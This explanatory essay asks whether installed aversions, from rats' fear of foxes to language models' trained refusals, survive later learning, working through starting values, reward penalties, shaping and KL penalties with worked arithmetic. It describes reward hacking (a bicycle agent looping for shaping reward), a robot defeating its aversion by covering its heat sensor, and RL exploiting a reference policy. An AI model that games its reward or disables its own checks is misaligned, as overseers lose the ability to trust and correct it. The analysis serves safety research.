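# Do installed aversions survive an agent's own lifetime learning?

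## What is an installed aversion, and what can learning do to it?

An agent has an installed aversion if it already tends to avoid something before the learning in question begins. Evolution installs aversions in animals. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts as innate both rats' dislike of the smell of fox urine and mice's defensive reaction to a looming shape. Engineers install aversions in machines, for example by building a robot to back away from heat or training a language model to refuse certain requests. What the animal or machine then learns from its own experience may leave the aversion intact, undo it, or have an intermediate effect that is easy to mistake for either.

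Suppose an animal or a robot has been averse to heat from the start, and its food lies on the far side of a hot plate, apart from a few scraps on the near side that are enough to live on. It stays with the scraps for weeks, then one day crosses the plate. The crossing alone doesn't show what has happened to the aversion. It might be gone, or it might be as strong as ever in an animal that now knows how good the food is. The robot might also have found a way to cover its heat sensor.

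### Two timescales

Two processes shaped that animal. A slow one, the outer loop, builds the learner, and a fast one, called lifetime learning or the inner loop, runs within each individual. For animals the outer loop is natural selection, which Zador describes as a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose signal is the number of offspring. What an individual learns stays with that individual. The same is true in *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019), which simulates agents that both evolve and learn. Offspring inherit genes but none of the connection strengths their parents acquired.

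Even an animal that can learn may benefit from having some behavior installed at birth. Zador compares two species, one that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and one that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end up equally good, the first has the advantage, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is useful when the world changes within a lifetime. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to find out for itself where the fruit is. The dangers of predators and burns change much less, and learning about them from experience can be fatal. A young rat that had to learn about foxes by meeting them would probably be killed before it learned to avoid them.

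For an artificial neural network, the usual counterpart of the outer loop is pretraining, a long first round of training on a large body of data. The counterpart of lifetime learning is fine-tuning, further training on something else. The comparison is useful but loose, because the genome carries rules from which each brain grows its wiring, whereas a pretrained network usually starts fine-tuning with all or most of its connection strengths, or weights, already in place. The genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain. By Zador's arithmetic, that list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, several hundred thousand times more than the genome's capacity of at most about a gigabyte.

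Nothing a rat learns rewrites its genes, so its pups will start out with the same dislike of foxes. Fine-tuning a model, however, can overwrite the weights in which pretraining stored an aversion, and the old weights are then lost unless somebody kept a copy.

There can be more than two loops. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) cites a scheme with three, in which evolution shapes how an animal learns whole families of tasks, which in turn shapes how it learns any one of them. "Outer" and "inner" are relative terms. When a company trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, that training is an inner loop relative to pretraining but part of the outer loop relative to a customer's later fine-tuning.

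### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from a score. The agent is in some situation (hungry, at the edge of the plate), takes an action (a step forward) and receives a reward, a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones. The reward function is the rule that sets this number. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as R(x, u), where x is the situation and u is the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

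Reward is immediate, while value is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from a situation onwards. The agent has to estimate values from experience, and a good agent chooses actions by these estimates rather than by the next reward alone.

Suppose the burn has a reward of −5, the scraps +1 and the food on the far side +8. Stepping onto the plate then has a bad reward but a good value, because crossing yields −5 + 8 = 3, which is more than the 1 from the scraps. If the food is only +4, crossing yields −1, so the agent should stay with its scraps. The burn's reward is −5 in both cases, so an agent can switch from never crossing to always crossing without any change in its reward function.

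In artificial intelligence, an engineer supplies the reward function. For animals, researchers ultimately trace motivation to evolution, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), evolution acts slowly, across generations, and changes what agents learn by changing their internal reward function, while learning acts fast, within one life.

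### Heat, pain and the glow of the plate

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened tissue damage. It can produce avoidance with very little involvement from the brain. UCSF's teaching page *Nociception versus Pain* describes how nerve fibres carry the signal to the spinal cord, where cells relay it to motor neurons that make the limb pull back. Pain, by contrast, is an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain since 2020 as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with tissue damage, or resembling one that is.

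Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. A patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate jumps during surgery shows nociception without pain, and a person with a phantom limb may have pain without nociception. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) explains that pathways running down from the brain can also weaken or strengthen the signal on its way up. So an animal that keeps walking on the hot plate may be in agony, or it may be feeling much less than usual, and the two cases look alike from the outside. But whether an aversion survives learning is a question about avoidance, so we can ask it without settling what a bee or a robot feels.

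The plate also glows. Recoil from burning contact is innate, but reluctance to approach a red glow is probably learned in most animals. Wiech and Tracey (2013), in *Pain, decisions, and actions*, describe the standard procedure for producing such a fear, in which an experimenter pairs a neutral signal, such as a geometric shape, with something painful until the signal alone sets off the fear response. A child learns about a hot stove in much the same way. Agents also learn when pain they expected doesn't come. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* describes a patient who finds, some weeks after knee surgery, that bending the knee no longer hurts and so has no more reason to avoid it.

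If the hot plate is unplugged, the animal may learn to walk across it without losing its aversion to heat. A careless observer would mistakenly report that the aversion had gone.

### Four places to put an aversion

A designer who wants the robot to keep off the plate can put the aversion in any of four places, and natural selection can act on the same four.

The most direct kind of installed aversion is a starting policy or reflex, such as stepping back when the floor is hot. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* likens animals' automatic approach and withdrawal responses to a program in which somebody has fixed the best action for each situation in advance. These responses need no learning, but they go wrong in situations that are exceptions to the rule. They can also be very persistent. *Safety out of control* describes experiments, in admittedly unnatural settings,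 where squirrel monkeys received shocks for pulling at a restraint. The shocks themselves made the monkeys pull, so they kept pulling and getting shocked. A neural network's starting policy isn't protected from change in this way, since training can revise it as soon as it begins.

The designer could instead leave the policy open and set the starting value estimates, so that the robot initially estimates the plate's value at, say, −10. Learning can correct this estimate, at least if the robot ever steps on the plate.

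If the aversion is in the reward function instead, learning does not change it. Every contact with the heat scores −5, whether it is the first or the thousandth. Whatever the robot learns about the plate and what lies beyond it, the burn still counts against crossing.

The fourth place is a separate module that learning does not alter. *EVO-RL* (2020) defines instinctive behaviour as the inherited part that cannot change within the agent's lifetime, and learned behaviour as an extension of it. The agent's overall behaviour combines the two. These places can overlap. In *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks*, the genes fix the module that produces the reward signals, and only the module that chooses actions learns, so the fixed module is in effect a reward function that learning cannot change.

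A protected module may still lose influence. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent with a fear system beside an ordinary reward learner. The fear system is only partly installed, because the withdrawal response is built in but the agent learns which places to fear. A weight, ω, sets how much the fear system counts in each decision. One of their mazes resembles the hot plate, with a reward of 0.1 at one end and a reward of 1 at the other, beyond painful ground that carries a penalty of at least 0.5. Allowing for delay, the larger reward is only marginally better, and an agent with ω at zero went each way about equally often. The higher ω was fixed, the less the agent learned about the end with the larger reward. In a different maze, the researchers let ω vary with the agent's uncertainty, and it fell as the agent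 learned its way around, settling at 0.42. The agent kept its separate memory of punishment, but that memory had less influence on its behavior.

### Six outcomes and how to tell them apart

| Outcome | State of the aversion | At the hot plate |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Works as it did at the start | The animal stays with its scraps |
| Outweighed | Full strength, but a larger gain wins the choice | It crosses for rich food and not for poor food |
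| Suppressed | Still stored, but later learning blocks its expression | It crosses calmly in the room where it practised and balks in another |
| Reversed | The same stimulus now attracts | It seeks out the plate with no food in sight |
| Erased | The stored basis is gone | It treats the plate as ordinary floor, anywhere and after any delay, until fresh training |
| Bypassed | The agent has changed what the aversion can detect | The robot covers its heat sensor and walks across |

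Override means acting against an aversion that is still present, so it takes in the outweighed and the suppressed cases.

The simplest test is to take the incentive away. Laboratories can do this with real versions of the hot plate. *Preclinical orofacial pain assays and measures and chronic primary orofacial pain research* describes one in which rats or mice can drink sweetened condensed milk only while pressing their faces against a metal surface. The experimenters train them with the metal at room temperature and then heat it. They count a lick as a success and a touch without a lick as a failed attempt.

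Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, varied the incentive to feed at hot feeders. Two feeders held 40% sugar solution, and two others held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. The researchers then heated the first pair to 55 °C. The poorer the cool alternative, the more the bees fed at the hot feeders. Where all the feeders held 40%, so that the hot ones offered no extra sugar, the hot feeders' share of visits fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The avoidance was present in the other groups too, but the sugar outweighed it. Each bee met only one pairing of concentrations, so the study compares different bees and did not test what happens when a bee used to the incentive loses it.

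If an animal still steps onto the hot plate when nothing lies beyond it, its behavior needs a different explanation. If it prefers the hot plate to a cool one, the aversion has reversed. If it seems not to care, the aversion may be suppressed or erased, and to find out which, the experimenter has to test again after a delay or with the plate somewhere else. This method comes from work on extinction, the decline of a fear response when the feared signal keeps coming without harm. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes how such fears can return with time or in the old setting, which they could not do if they had been erased.

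If the aversion doesn't come back, the experimenter can retrain it and time the relearning. Animals that have dropped a rewarded behaviour usually pick it up again much faster than they first learned it, an effect that *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* calls fast reacquisition. An animal never learned its inborn aversions, so there is no first learning curve to compare. The experimenter has to use another agent that never had the aversion as the comparison, which is easy to arrange with robots but hard with rats.

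Fast relearning can also be misleading. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports evolved networks whose built-in structure did not show in their baseline performance but made them learn about ten times faster. An agent that quickly relearns an aversion might likewise be good at learning aversions of that kind, and have kept nothing of the old one. Teaching it a new aversion of similar difficulty would help distinguish this from retention. A single balk in an unfamiliar room is still enough to rule out erasure, but calm crossings only make erasure more likely, however many there are.

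All these tests assume that the agent can still sense heat. A robot with tape over its heat sensor will cross with or without food, in any room and after any wait, and burning it again will teach it nothing, so its aversion will seem completely erased. Removing the tape and seeing whether the robot backs away would test whether the aversion is still there.

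## Does it matter whether the aversion is a starting point or part of the reward?

Whether the aversion is a starting point or part of the reward matters more than how strong it is. Experience wears away a low starting estimate of the plate's value, however low it was. A penalty in the reward function lasts, but a large enough gain outweighs it. An aversion in the starting policy can fade like the estimate or last like the penalty, depending on whether training penalises the agent for moving away from that policy.

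### A low starting value

Somebody has unplugged the plate, so crossing it now brings a reward of +1, and staying put brings 0. The robot doesn't know this. It starts with an estimate, Q, of −10 for crossing, and after each crossing it corrects the estimate by a standard rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that it corrects each time. The error is 11 at the start. With α = 0.1, each crossing removes a tenth of what remains, so after n crossings

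Qₙ = 1 − 11 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate is −8.9 after one crossing, −2.8 after ten and −0.08 after 22. It turns positive on the 23rd, and from then on the robot prefers crossing to staying put. After 50 crossings the estimate is 0.94, and the robot behaves almost exactly like one that never had the aversion. Learning has erased the aversion because the −10 was only a number in memory that could be overwritten.

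Each tenfold increase in the strength of the starting aversion makes it last only about 22 more crossings. A starting value of −100 lasts until the 44th crossing, and one of −1,000 lasts until the 66th. An agent that sets its estimate to the plain average of its rewards so far loses the aversion at the first crossing, whatever the starting value.

These are counts of crossings, and a robot that always picks the action with the higher estimate never crosses. More generally, Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that with enough tries, Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning such estimates, reaches the correct values from any starting values if the learning rate falls in a suitable way and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

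That guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change. If somebody plugs the plate back in and each crossing now scores −5, a robot whose estimate is an average over 1,000 safe crossings needs 200 burns before that estimate falls to zero. With α fixed at 0.1, it needs only two. Both robots relearn only because burns lower their reward. If the plate instead slowly damages the robot's wheels and no reward term measures the damage, the starting value was the only protection, and nothing will restore it once learning has erased it.

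### A penalty in the reward function

If the starting estimates are instead 0 and the reward function includes a penalty of −10 for every contact with the plate, crossing brings 1 − 10 = −9. The robot's estimate falls towards −9 and stays there, and further experience only makes it more accurate.

However, the penalty cannot prevent the robot's first contact with the plate, because the robot has not yet learned a low estimate. One contact then lowers the estimate only to −0.9. If the first contact can kill, as with the young rat and the fox, the agent also needs a reflex or a low starting value.

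Any gain above 10 outweighs the penalty, just as any gain above 5 would outweigh the burn of −5 in the earlier example. The gain can be spread over many steps. Most reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. If crossing brings +1 on every later step, those rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 19 when γ is 0.95. A robot with a γ of 0.95 therefore crosses and one with a γ of 0.9 doesn't, although both have the same penalty and the same food. If the robot instead receives the −10 only when it gets burned, and one crossing in twenty burns it, the expected penalty is 0.5 per crossing.

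Engineers have often set such penalties far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compare the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway with the total for leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashes the higher total.

They then worked out how much risk each reward function would accept, by finding the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

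G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for each outcome. With −10 for a crash, +1 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, p is 10/11, so driving is worthwhile as long as fewer than one trip in eleven ends in a crash. By this test, even the strictest of the nine reward functions would make driving worthwhile at about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

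Raising the collision penalty can keep a learner from improving, because one that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. Even then the penalty is finite, so enough reward elsewhere could outweigh it, and only a hard constraint would rule that out.

The robot's estimates may also be wrong where it has little experience. A robot that has learned about the plate in the kitchen may misjudge one in the garage, particularly if a neural network makes the estimates. It may cross the garage plate once or many times before the penalty corrects the estimate.

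### Penalties that cancel out

Some reward terms behave like starting values. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward indefinitely.

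Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They prove that, under standard conditions, adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no other form of shaping can guarantee this without assumptions about the environment and its rewards.

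Let Φ be −10 on the hot plate and 0 everywhere else, with γ at 0.9. Stepping onto the plate subtracts 9 from the robot's reward. Stepping off one time step later adds 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. With a plain penalty, the robot would not recover the loss by leaving.

The same cancellation happens on any route. When Grześ adds up the shaping rewards over N steps, every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

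γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

Because the robot's actions can change where an episode ends, though not where it starts, the potential has to be zero at every ending, even if the episode stops only because time ran out. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first ending scores 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99. A robot whose battery dies on the plate would never get its deposit back unless the designer had set that final potential to zero.

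Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values. For example, suppose two robots both have α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. Robot A starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives the shaping rewards. Robot B receives no shaping rewards, but its estimates for every action available on the plate start at −10.

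Both robots step onto the plate. Robot A gets −10 and lowers its estimate for stepping on from 0 to −1. Robot B gets nothing, but it already values being on the plate at −10, so it makes the same correction. Both then walk to the far side, where the episode ends, and collect +1. Robot A also gets its 10 back, so its estimate for walking on rises from 0 to 1.1. Robot B's rises from −10 to −8.9. Both robots make equal corrections, so B's estimates on the plate stay exactly 10 below A's.

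Wiewiora shows by induction that this continues for as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Subtracting 10 from the estimate for every action in a situation doesn't change the differences between the estimates. The two learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities if their policies depend only on those differences, as nearly all policies in reinforcement learning do.

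So an aversion of this kind can change how an agent learns, but not the optimal policy it eventually reaches. Robot B is an ordinary learner with odd starting values, which Q-learning corrects in the long run. Unlike the −10 in the first example, which was attached to the act of crossing, a potential is attached to a situation, so it doesn't make the robot's first step onto the plate any less likely. But learning corrects both kinds of starting value.

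Learning the optimal policy can take a very long time. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. Müller and Kudenko used the best possible potential function to train an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and changed only the starting values, which left the optimal policy the same. The agent soon found the way when the starting values were 0, but when they were −1 or +1 it had still not settled on the right route after 100,000 steps.

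The equivalence holds only under certain conditions. The learner must keep a separate estimate for each situation and action, as in a table. The potential must also stay fixed. Müller and Kudenko report that shaping with a changing potential still preserves the optimal policy but no longer matches any set of starting values. The shaping must use the same γ as the learner, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict.

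*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the starting values. Subtracting 1 from every reward, with γ at 0.9, lowers every true value by 10. Starting estimates that were about right are then 10 too high, so the penalty makes the agent more inclined to try whatever it hasn't tried yet. Müller and Kudenko add that in tasks that end, such a shift can also change the optimal policy, for example by giving the agent a reason to finish early.

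In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so an action's starting value can disappear before the agent ever tries that action. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) set ten networks to begin with high outputs and trained them on a few data points. The outputs for other inputs changed too, by very different amounts from one network to another. They wanted high starting values to encourage exploration, but low ones should be just as unstable. A robot that learns this way might lose its aversion to the plate while learning about the stairs. To fix the problem, the researchers kept the optimism outside the network, as a separate bonus that shrinks with the number of tries.

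### A starting policy with a KL penalty

The designer could also put the aversion in the starting policy, so that the robot steps on the plate with a probability of one in a million. If training only maximises reward, this is just another starting point. Developers of language models often add a KL penalty, which charges the agent for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one it started with. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the reference policy gives to action a, and π(a) for the probability under the new policy. Training then maximises

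Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical, and β sets how heavily it is penalized.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

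r(a) − β(ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into one constant, gives

π∗(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

The best policy, π∗, is the reference policy, π₀, with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a shorter proof. If Z is the sum of π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π∗. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the objective is highest only when π equals π∗. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

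For the hot plate there are two actions, stepping on and staying off. Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant:

π∗(on)/π∗(off) = π₀(on)/π₀(off) × exp(Δ/β)

Δ is the reward advantage of stepping on. The odds of stepping on start at 1 to 999,999. They become even when exp(Δ/β) = 999,999, so Δ = β ln 999,999, or about 13.8β.

| Reward advantage of stepping on | Probability under the best policy |
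|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5β | 0.015% |
| 10β | 2.2% |
| 13.8β | about 50% |
| 15β | 77% |
| 20β | 99.8% |

A large enough advantage can therefore also overcome this aversion, and the advantage needed grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity. Making the action a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, raises the break-even advantage from 13.8β to 20.7β. Doubling β would raise it more. *Advantage Matching* (2026) shows that the same formula holds for tasks with many steps when long-run value replaces immediate reward, so later gains also count towards the advantage.

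The penalty also protects some aversions much better than others. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty applies when a policy does what the reference policy rarely does, but not when it fails to do everything the reference policy does. If the robot's starting policy is to back away from the plate half the time and stand still the other half, the penalty for always standing still is only β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

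In practice β is often small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a value of 0.001 for one of its training runs. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the break-even advantage for a one-in-a-million act would then be 0.0138, so the act would only have to raise the chance of a right answer by about 1.4 percentage points. At β = 0.04, the act would have to raise that chance by 55 points. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried β = 0.04 when training a model to do mathematics. This delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's proposed method, because it kept the model too close to its starting point. *DeepTool* (2026) set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

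Many developers also move the reference policy. The *DeepSeek-R1* run replaced it with the latest model every 400 steps. If training reached the best policy before each replacement, the exponential factor would apply again each time, and the same advantage of 1.38β in each round would make the one-in-a-million step as likely as not after ten rounds. Developers have a practical reason to move the reference. *ARMOR* found that holding a model to its original starting point late in training made its performance deteriorate rapidly.

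The formula describes where training would end up with unlimited experience. The *DeepSeek-R1* run sampled 512 answers per step, so a one-in-a-million act would turn up about once in 2,000 steps, and training can't reward an act that never occurs. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions up to thousands of attempts at each question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On one set of hard puzzles, though, its success rate in a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%. Training mostly made the model better at what it could already sometimes do. An act that starts out rare enough may therefore stay rare even when the formula predicts that the reward should make it common.

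A designer also can't easily check how rare an act is. Wu and colleagues calculate that if something never happens in 8,192 samples, its probability could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that probability, the break-even advantage is only 7.9β.

New situations weaken the penalty further. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference policy that has learned to predict what trusted people would do, as a pretrained language model roughly does. Those people might never step on the plate, but a good predictor that has never seen them near this kind of plate can't be sure of that. It therefore gives the step some probability, which the agent can exploit. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a modest KL penalty. The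 bound on that penalty doesn't depend directly on how much data the predictor has seen. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The proof concerns an idealized predictor. In a test with a real language model, they found that reinforcement learning exploited the probability the model gave to simple behaviors, with a result they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

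If the reference policy gives the step a probability of exactly zero, the formula does too, whatever the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the best policy does too. A language model's output layer normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so an exact zero has to come from a fixed rule outside the learned weights. A probability close to zero can destabilize training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) progressively narrowed a reference policy for continuous movements until it gave almost no probability to actions outside a small range. The KL penalty and the size of the training updates exploded, and performance fell.

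## Does evolution pass on behaviour or the rewards that train it?

A rat pup might inherit a finished behaviour, such as freezing at the smell of a fox, or it might inherit only a dislike of the smell and have to learn what to do about foxes. The difference matters because learning can gradually undo a starting tendency but not a penalty in the reward function. Researchers can study this by simulating thousands of lifetimes and comparing how agents with different inheritances fare.

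### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into a search problem. Take a learner A, with its own learning rule and its own limitations. Give it a reward function r, put it in a world w picked at random from those it might be born into, and let it live out its life. Its history h is everything that happens to it. A fitness function F then scores the history, for example by counting meals or offspring. The optimal reward function r∗ is the one with the highest expected score:

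r∗ = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], over all r in R, with w ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩

R is the set of reward functions that the learner's body can compute, P is the distribution of worlds, and ⟨A(r), w⟩ is learner A living in world w with reward function r. The expectation 𝔼 averages over worlds and chance events within each life.

The learner spends its life looking for a policy that collects as much r as possible, and it never sees F. The formula therefore describes an outer search over reward functions and an inner search over policies. One candidate in R is fitness itself, which would reward each meal if F counts meals. The optimal reward function can't do worse than that candidate, but it might do better.

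Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between lifetimes. An agent's fitness rose by one for every time step on which it wasn't hungry, and eating prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After it drank, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

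They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04, although thirst isn't part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Agents with a stronger aversion were thirsty less often but ate too little.

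An aversion can be worth installing even when the thing avoided doesn't lower fitness directly, and a stronger aversion isn't always better. An inherited route to the water would have been much less useful, since it would have led to the wrong corner in three lives out of four. The reward function encoded the fact that thirst gets in the way of eating, which was true in every world, and each agent learned where its own water was.

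A second experiment hid the food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave −0.05 for most hungry states but −0.01 when one of the boxes was half open, so agents learned to open boxes long before the food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning once it did.

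A high starting estimate for opening boxes would probably have worn off during those 10,000 empty steps. Singh, Lewis and colleagues make this argument about shaping rewards in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Wiewiora had already shown that shaping rewards are equivalent to starting values. Similarly, if an animal needs an aversion only late in life and can unlearn it before then, evolution has to put it where learning can't change it.

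Their most extreme result comes from a world with three dead-end corridors and one worm. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when on the same square. It planned ahead with a learned model of its world, but the model had no memory of where the agent had just been, so it predicted food where the agent had eaten before. Over 10,000 steps, agents with fitness as their reward ate 1.1 worms on average, agents that moved at random ate 60.5, and agents with the best reward function ate 408.7. That function had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing whatever the agent had not done recently in that spot.

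Rewarding fitness failed because of the learner's limitations. With unlimited time, a stable world and a learning rule that is sure to find the best policy, a reward for fitness alone would be enough. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly conclude that if people fully understood the causes of everything around them, a desire for as many descendants as possible would lead to more descendants than separate desires for food and sex. Real animals live short lives and understand little, so the separate desires work better for them.

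These experiments show how much a well-chosen reward function can help. They don't show that natural selection would find one, since the researchers found theirs by trying thousands of candidates. The agents also couldn't inherit behaviour. In the grid with food and water, for instance, every agent started life with estimates close to zero.

### Inheriting both

David Ackley and Michael Littman let agents inherit both behaviour and the rewards that train it in a simulation published in 1991. Their agents live among plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and each has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a movement. Its starting weights come from the agent's parents, and learning changes them. The evaluation network turns the same sensory input into a single number that rates the current situation. The agent also inherits this network's weights, but they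 stay fixed for life.

The evaluation network trains the action network. If the evaluation network's number goes up after a move, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances, and if it goes down, less likely. An agent whose evaluation network gives a low number near carnivores will therefore learn to keep away from them, even if its action network initially made it walk towards them.

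The inherited evaluation resembles a value estimate more than a reward, as Singh, Lewis and Barto noted, but experience can't correct it. It also produces aversions that are hard to unlearn. If the evaluation drops when the agent steps onto a hot plate, the agent becomes less likely to take that step again, however much food it finds on the far side ten steps later, because it learns only from the change in evaluation from one moment to the next. Food could outweigh the heat only if the agent could already sense the food and the step brought it closer.

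Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the others, but they gave no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. Each run ended after 2,000 steps or when every agent had died.

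| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Runs in which agents survived all 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Agents that both evolved and learned did best, but they survived only about 6% longer than agents that only learned. Agents that only evolved did slightly worse than agents that walked at random. Runs of 2,000 steps are probably too short for selection to do much. The form of the policy mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents that learned without evolving survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural agents that both evolved and learned.

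### From reward to instinct

Over many more generations, the two inheritances could affect each other. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can steer evolution even though no animal passes on what it has learned. An animal with poor instincts may still survive and breed if it can learn a useful behaviour. Descendants born with instincts closer to that behaviour have less to learn and spend less of their youth making dangerous mistakes. If they therefore leave more young, the behaviour gradually becomes innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

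In a world like Ackley and Littman's, the evaluation network might at first train each agent to run from carnivores. Many generations later, agents might be born with action networks that already make them run. The aversion would then be encoded in the starting policy as well as in the evaluation network, and learning can change the starting policy.

The evaluation that originally taught agents to run from carnivores might also decay. Once every agent runs from birth, that evaluation matters less for survival, so selection does less to remove mutations that damage it. A population could end up inheriting the instinct to run along with a faulty evaluation. Its young would run from carnivores at first, then learn to stop over their lives. The harm would depend on how fast they learned and how long they lived.

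The Baldwin effect also depends on learning being slow or risky. If every agent can learn a behaviour quickly and safely, those born with it have little or no advantage for selection to act on. Researchers call this the hiding effect, because learning hides the differences between good and bad genes.

### Agents that lost interest in mating

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, found both a hiding effect and a worse problem. They put 500 agents on a large grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. Agents could mate whenever they were old enough and found a willing partner, but each parent gave a third of its energy to the child. The reward for each action was the energy the agent gained or lost, and at first this included mating.

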